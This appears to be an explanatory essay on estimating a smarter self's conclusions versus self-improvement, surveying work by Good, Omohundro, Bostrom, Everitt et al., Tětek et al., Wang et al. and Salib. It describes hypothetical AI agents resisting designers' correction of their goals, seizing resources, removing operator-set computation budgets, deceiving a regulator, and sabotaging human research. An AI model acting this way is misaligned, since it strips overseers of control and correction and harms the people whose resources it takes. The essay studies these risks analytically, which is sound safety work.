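An agent that uses the value of computation has to know how good its own thinking is. In the two-option example, suppose the agent believes its forecast is right 80 percent of the time when the true figure is 60 percent. It gets the forecast and takes B whenever the forecast is favourable. Its choices are then worth 9.9 on average, or 9.8 after subtracting 0.1 for the forecast, so it would have been better off taking A immediately. If it instead believes that an 80 percent forecast is right only 60 percent of the time, it never gets one and misses the gain of 0.6.

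Language-model agents often leave this kind of self-assessment to people. In *Position*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) find that most current systems rely on fixed routines designed by people. They argue that to keep improving, agents will need to do more of the work themselves by judging their own abilities, planning what and how to learn, and evaluating whether the plan worked.

One of their examples is STaR, a 2022 method in which a model attempts problems and then trains on the attempts that reached the right answer. The model doesn't assess what it can do or change how it learns. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, does keep track of its skills, and it chooses its next task partly by what it seems ready to learn. It did better than agents that followed a curriculum written by an expert. But it learns every skill by the same routine and doesn't check whether another would work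 better.

Liu and van der Schaar also cite Song and colleagues (2024), who found that repeated self-improvement becomes less effective when a model's ability to produce answers outgrows its ability to check them. An improved agent may then be less able to judge whether more thinking would help, because its impression of its answers is less reliable than the answers themselves.

The potential to save computation is clearest for models that can answer either directly or after long reasoning. Later reasoning often leaves the answer unchanged, and then the value of computation is negative. Suppose long reasoning uses computation worth 1 unit and improves the answer on one question in ten, by an amount worth 5. Always reasoning at length then loses 0.5 per question compared with always answering directly. Now suppose a quick test flags 80 percent of the questions on which reasoning would help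 and 10 percent of the others. If the model reasons at length only on flagged questions, it does so on 17 percent of all questions, which gains an average of 0.4 per question and uses 0.17 in computation. The difference is 0.23 per question, so the test is worth running if it uses less computation than that.

If a model reasons at length only about flagged questions, and its test for flagging them overlooks a certain type of hard question, its record will contain no evidence of the mistake. The model can correct this by also reasoning at length about a few questions chosen at random, much as Christiano's machine triggers a deliberation on 1 percent of its questions. In the example, randomly checking one in a hundred unflagged questions would cost less than 0.01 per question.

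## Whether estimating avoids the dangers of improving

An agent that weighs the benefits of thinking against its drawbacks will sometimes find that it would do better with a faster machine or a better program. It could then improve itself instead of estimating what an improved version would conclude. Many researchers think self-improvement would be dangerous in a capable enough agent. If they are right, estimating might be the safer choice.

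One worry is that an agent that improves itself could use its new abilities to improve itself further. In 1965 I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. How far it would go depends on how much each redesign adds. If every redesign doubles a program's speed, ten redesigns make it about a thousand times faster. If the first redesign adds 100 percent to the program's current speed, the second 50 percent, the third 25 percent and so on, the program never reaches five times its original speed.

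Another worry, which Stephen Omohundro raised in 2008, is that an agent with almost any goal has reason to gain resources, because they help it achieve the goal. In an example from Hibbard, an agent that only wants to win chess games may dismantle the world for material to enlarge its chess brain.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a case that is closer to estimating. An AI has the task of finding out whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved claim about prime numbers, is true. It turns the solar system, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer, into computers, only to reach that one conclusion. Even giving an AI a very small task may not prevent this behaviour. Salib's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), drawing on Bostrom, describes an AI that has to clean the dust from exactly one room. The AI might use a large share of the world's resources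 to recheck its work, because it can always reduce the chance of a mistake a little further.

### When an agent would keep its goals

Omohundro also argued that an intelligent agent would protect its goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions pursue them too. An agent that started with good goals could then improve itself without losing them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out when this is true.

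In their model, each action has two parts. The agent does something in the world, and it chooses the policy that it will use at the next step. Utilities run from 0 to 1 and are discounted by γ, as in Hibbard's model. The model covers three types of agent:

- A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on choosing by its present policy even if it changes that policy.
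- A realistic agent judges the future by its present utility function and predicts correctly how a change of policy would affect its later actions.

Suppose the bridge program gives one verdict per step, gets a utility of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if wrong, and is right 90 percent of the time. With γ = 0.9, carrying on is worth 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The program could rewrite its utility function to return 1 whatever happens. Its later versions would then have no reason to judge carefully. Suppose they would be right only half the time.

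A hedonistic program values the rewrite at 1 / 0.1 = 10, so it goes ahead. A realistic program still scores itself on correct verdicts, so it values the rewrite at 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 and refuses. An ignorant program expects to keep judging as it does now, so it values both options at 9 and might make the rewrite by accident.

For the realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues prove a general result. Write Q₁(h, a) for the value of taking action a after history h, judged by the original utility function. Write π₁ for the agent's first policy and πₜ for the policy it has reached by step t. If π₁ is optimal, then

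Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

for every history h that the agent actually reaches. Its later policies may differ from the first, but they choose equally good actions. The proof goes one step at a time. If a new policy would do worse after some possible observation, choosing it would lower the agent's expected utility, so an optimal agent won't choose it.

The theorem assumes that the agent always makes the best choice and knows what each modification would do. It also assumes that modifying the program has no direct effect on the agent's utility or on what it expects to observe. But the agent can make any change at any time, so the result doesn't depend on restricting its access to its own code.

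The agent may also keep bad goals. If its utility function contains a mistake, Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist the designers' attempts to correct it. The agent might also remove its own ability to learn new values, or stop exploring. The theorem doesn't prevent it from tampering with what it observes, such as by altering a chess program to report wins. The theorem also doesn't limit the agent's power, so Hibbard's chess agent could dismantle the world without changing its goal.

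### How rewriting can make small errors grow

A bounded agent doesn't always make the best choice, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use the same model for agents that fall slightly short. An ε-optimizer is an agent whose expected discounted utility is within ε of the best possible. If it can rewrite itself, its expected shortfall at step t can be as large as

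min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ)).

The second term is the most that any agent could gain from that step onwards, so an agent that falls short by that much gains nothing. The first term comes from discounting, since a loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹ · δ at the start. An ε-optimizer may accept any loss that counts as no more than ε, so it may accept a change that will ruin it much later.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the most an agent can gain is 10, and the worst case develops like this:

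| Step | Largest expected shortfall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 |

By contrast, an agent that keeps its program and stays within ε of the best at every step never falls short by more than 0.01. Heavier discounting speeds up the decline. With γ = 0.5, an agent can gain at most 2, and the worst-case agent has lost all of that by step 9.

Other flaws don't grow in this way. If an agent always makes the choice it considers best, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose up to 0.2. If its probabilities are wrong by up to 0.01 instead, it can lose up to about 1.65. These losses are larger than 0.01, but rewriting doesn't add to them, because the agent picks the rewrites that are best according to its nearly correct knowledge.

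Tětek and colleagues present these as worst cases, and they assume that the agent can make any change to itself, that nobody corrects it and that it runs indefinitely. The decline also wouldn't matter to someone who really cared as little about the distant future as the agent does. But designers often discount the future only to make planning manageable, and a council wants its bridges to be safe in fifty years.

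Tětek and colleagues point out that, in their model, knowing about its own imperfection wouldn't necessarily help an agent rewrite itself more carefully, because its reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors. They still think agents that can reason about their limits would be worth studying.

### Changes that raise utility but damage learning

An agent can also make itself worse at learning while its scores go up. Suppose the bridge program has the records of 30 old bridges and looks for a rule that matches the pattern of failures. If it considers a few simple rules, a match is good evidence that the rule will work on the next bridge. But if it considers so many rules that at least one would match whichever of the 2³⁰ possible patterns occurred, a match is no evidence about the next bridge.

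The VC dimension of a family of rules measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of cases for which every possible pattern of outcomes has a matching rule in the family. If the VC dimension is finite, a standard theorem guarantees that a learner with enough examples will find a rule nearly as good as the best in the family, wherever the examples come from.

In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove that this guarantee survives self-modification exactly when there is a finite limit on the VC dimension of every family the agent could reach. Their agent makes any change that it can prove would immediately raise its utility. If its utility rewards both a better match to existing data and greater flexibility, it can keep adding flexibility until no amount of data would be enough. Leaving out the reward for flexibility doesn't remove the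 risk, because other changes that raise utility may add flexibility too.

Their remedy is to accept a change only if it lowers the error on separate test data by a clear margin and keeps the agent's flexibility below a limit that depends on how much data the agent has. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least an amount τ. If the error starts at 20 percent, the lowest possible error within the limit is 5 percent and τ is one percentage point, the agent can make at most 15 changes. In one of their experiments, an agent without these checks ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for an agent with them.

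The theorem assumes independent examples from a source that never changes, an assumption that would fail if the town started building a new type of bridge. It also covers changes to only one part of the agent's design at a time. An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn well, as large neural networks often do despite being very flexible. Wang, Dorchen and Jin accept that this flexibility may be fine for a single model, but argue that the risk builds up in an agent that expands itself hundreds of times. The gap in their experiment is too small to show how serious the risk would be in practice.

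### The case for estimating

An agent that only estimates a smarter self's conclusions can leave its own program alone, so it avoids these particular ways of going wrong. We can state the wider case for estimating as three premises:

1. The danger of a smarter agent comes from the capability and resources that it actually has.
2. An estimate of a smarter self's conclusions gives much of the benefit of being smarter.
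3. A fixed budget of time and memory limits how much capability an agent can gain by estimating.

If all three are true, an agent can get much of the benefit with little of the danger. The bridge program seems to be an example, since it works for an hour, reports a 90 percent chance of a pass, and ends up no more powerful than it was. But good conclusions are a large part of what makes an agent capable, so an estimate can hardly be very useful without also making the agent more capable.

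#### Does the danger require a smarter agent?

As with Deep Blue's moves, an agent that knows what a smarter agent would choose can make the same choice. A weak program that could reliably estimate how a much smarter version of itself would trade shares could make the same profits. If the smarter version planned to deceive the regulator, the weak program could carry out that plan too. So the first premise seems right when the agent estimates a verdict for an engineer to read in a report, but wrong when it estimates open-ended plans and then carries them out.

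The estimate might also recommend self-improvement. Suppose the agent asks what a smarter version of itself would do in its position. If Omohundro is right, the smarter version would probably get more computing power. If the agent defers to that answer, it will make the improvement that estimating was supposed to replace.

Even without such a recommendation, an agent that wants accurate estimates has a reason to want more computing power, as Hibbard's agent does.

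The cost of computing can limit how much computing power an agent acquires. Suppose the bridge program makes errors on a fraction 0.1 / n of designs when it uses n computers. The second computer lowers the error rate from 10 percent to 5 percent, and each further computer lowers it by a smaller amount. If a correct verdict is worth 1 and each computer costs 0.001 per design, the program should stop at ten computers. If each costs 0.000001, it should stop at 316. If the program can take computers from other people and doesn't count their loss as a cost, as with Bostrom's AI, it should never stop. Weighing the value of computation therefore limits how much computing power an agent acquires only if the agent counts the costs to everyone else.

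#### How much of the benefit does an estimate give?

Estimates are most useful when an agent has to choose between options it already has. The council can act on a 90 percent chance of a pass. It gains much less from learning that a smarter program would probably find a design costing half as much, because it still doesn't have the design. Similarly, an agent that wants a proof or a new medicine needs the content of its smarter self's conclusion, which a probability doesn't supply.

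A detailed enough estimate may amount to running the smarter reasoner. Suppose the council wants the full report that the thousand-hour analysis would produce, with the stress in every joint. To get every figure right, the program would probably have to do most of the analysis. That would be slow but harmless, because a structural analysis has no goals. A smarter self might have goals, and an exact simulation of it would give the same answers it would, including any chosen to influence the reader. The agent could confine the simulation to its own memory, but the agent would still read the answers.

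A less detailed estimate lets an agent avoid running the reasoner, but it can still produce a bad answer. As with considered judgement, a process that looks for the most convincing answer can settle on a harmful one.

#### What does a fixed budget limit?

A budget gives more protection against a smarter self that has more time than against one with a better design. A budget of one hour prevents the bridge program from running its thousand-hour version on the same machine, but not from running a better-designed version for an hour. If the program could simulate the better algorithm, it would already have the improvement, because simulating the algorithm would be the same as using it.

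A budget for each question also doesn't limit what the agent learns over many questions. If the program learns from each estimate, as MuZero learns from each search, it will achieve more in its next hour than in its last. A bridge program that has learned to forecast its long analyses is a better bridge program. Everitt and colleagues wouldn't count this as self-modification, because in their model a single policy can include everything the agent will ever learn. But the agent still becomes more capable, which is what the third premise was about.

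The agent may also have a reason to remove the budget. If it cares only about accurate verdicts, and longer calculations would make its verdicts more accurate, then it should change the budget if it can.

### Limits on the estimate and what they cost

An operator could enforce the budget from outside by controlling the power supply and preventing the agent from renting other machines. This protects the third premise better than a limit in the agent's own code. A fixed budget does the most harm on questions that deserve extra thought. A footbridge over a ditch and a motorway bridge would both get an hour, although a mistake about the motorway bridge could kill hundreds of people. The operator could allow more time for important bridges, but the agent would then have a reason to make every bridge look important.

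A designer could try to avoid this by writing the limit into the utility function. Everitt and colleagues mention that the function could punish every self-modification. But some changes are useful, such as one that makes the program faster without changing its behaviour, and they think it may be hard to write a function that allows only those changes. Formal proofs could confirm that a rewrite keeps the limit in place, although they wouldn't necessarily cover computers that the agent rents elsewhere.

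Another option is to accept only coarse estimates. If the bridge program may report only a probability rounded to the nearest 10 percent, it has 11 possible answers, so each answer carries at most about 3.5 bits of information. That is far too little for a new program or a persuasive argument, though a thousand answers could together carry about 430 bytes.

Rounding removes detail that the council may need. Suppose again that a safe bridge is worth 1 and an unsafe one −9, so that building is worthwhile only if the chance that the bridge is safe is above 90 percent. If the program's true estimate is 93 percent, building has an expected value of 0.3. If it is 87 percent, the expected value is −0.3. The program reports 90 percent in both cases. The report also contains no reasoning for the engineer to check.

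The operator could also restrict the questions, for example by letting the bridge program answer whether a design is safe, but not what it should do next or how to redesign itself. This removes the most direct route from an estimate to self-improvement, but the boundary is hard to draw. "How could we judge bridges more accurately?" is a question about bridges, and a good answer might be a better program. The restriction also rules out some of the questions on which a smarter self would be most useful, including how to make smarter agents safe.

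A program under all three limits could still show a council which of fifty designs deserve a full analysis, and that seems safe and useful. It couldn't do much for someone who wants an invention or a long-term plan.

### Would an AI want to improve itself?

In a 2024 paper published by Lawfare, Salib, a law professor, argues that the danger is smaller than most accounts assume because capable AI systems would have good reasons not to improve themselves. People worry about building AI smarter than themselves because nobody knows how to make sure it has the right goals. An AI that builds a smarter AI, or turns itself into one, faces the same problem.

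Salib's main example is an AI that makes paper clips. If it builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, the new AI may take apart the hardware the first one runs on. The first AI could copy its own goal into the new one, but if each gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, they become competitors.

The first AI could instead arrange for its successor to share the same source of reward. That may not work either, because an AI can learn to value something that merely accompanied reward in training. For example, the first AI may have come to value bending wire into paper clips. Its successor might discover that casting the clips is faster, and come to value casting. The successor would then have the wrong goal from the first AI's point of view.

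Salib supports this step with an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests. Training always had more chests than keys, so the AI learned to collect every key. When the researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

Whether an AI would hold back from improving AI depends on the order in which it gains three abilities. Salib expects it to be able first to recognize the danger, then to improve AI, and only then to give an improved AI the goals it wants, because the later abilities seem to include the earlier ones. To improve AI, a system has to understand what a more capable agent with different goals might do and also have advanced knowledge of machine learning. There also seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one with a chosen set of goals. Salib therefore predicts that progress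 would level off for a time once AI reached roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems could decide.

Competition might push AI systems to improve anyway, as it does AI companies. But Salib thinks AI systems could cooperate more easily than people, because they might be able to inspect each other's code and there would be few of them at first. They might even sabotage human research to stop people from building more capable systems.

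*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, takes the opposite view, that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib's argument is a good reply when an improvement might change the AI's goal, but it is much weaker when the goal would stay the same.

Faster hardware is the clearest case, because the same program would run more quickly with the same goals. Wang, Dorchen and Jin show that moving to an equivalent machine changes the number of examples an agent needs to learn by at most a constant factor. Hardware alone can produce a much smarter self. In the bridge example, a machine a thousand times faster would reach the thousand-hour verdict in an hour with the same code.

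Salib accepts that this kind of improvement is relatively low-risk for the AI, but gives two replies. First, the AI would have to do a lot in the physical world, perhaps including building a chip factory, and people might notice and stop it. This is less convincing if the AI can rent computers. Second, a large increase in speed might itself change the AI's priorities. A simulated human brain running at very high speed would find it hard to deal with a slow world, and would probably approach problems differently from the original person. That is plausible for a thousandfold increase but much less so for a doubling, and an AI could double its speed several times and check its behaviour after each step.

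The argument is reassuring only until an AI finds out how to pass on its goals. The AI would then have no further reason to avoid improving itself, and its goals might be bad for people. Salib hopes that people would solve the problem first, since they would be working on it with about the same ability as the AI.

If Salib is right, an AI that can't trust a successor has its own reason to prefer estimating, since it could learn some of what the successor would conclude without creating a rival. It would have to keep the estimate coarse, because fully simulating the successor could create the same rival.

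His argument applies to AI systems that decide for themselves whether to improve. At present, people make that decision, and they already use AI to help build its successors. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure, which is the company's own, overstates how much of the research is automated, because people may still choose the experiments and judge the results. engineering87's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), a blog post about the Anthropic report, argues that the speed of using AI to build its successors is less interesting than the capacity of this process to carry errors from one version to the next.
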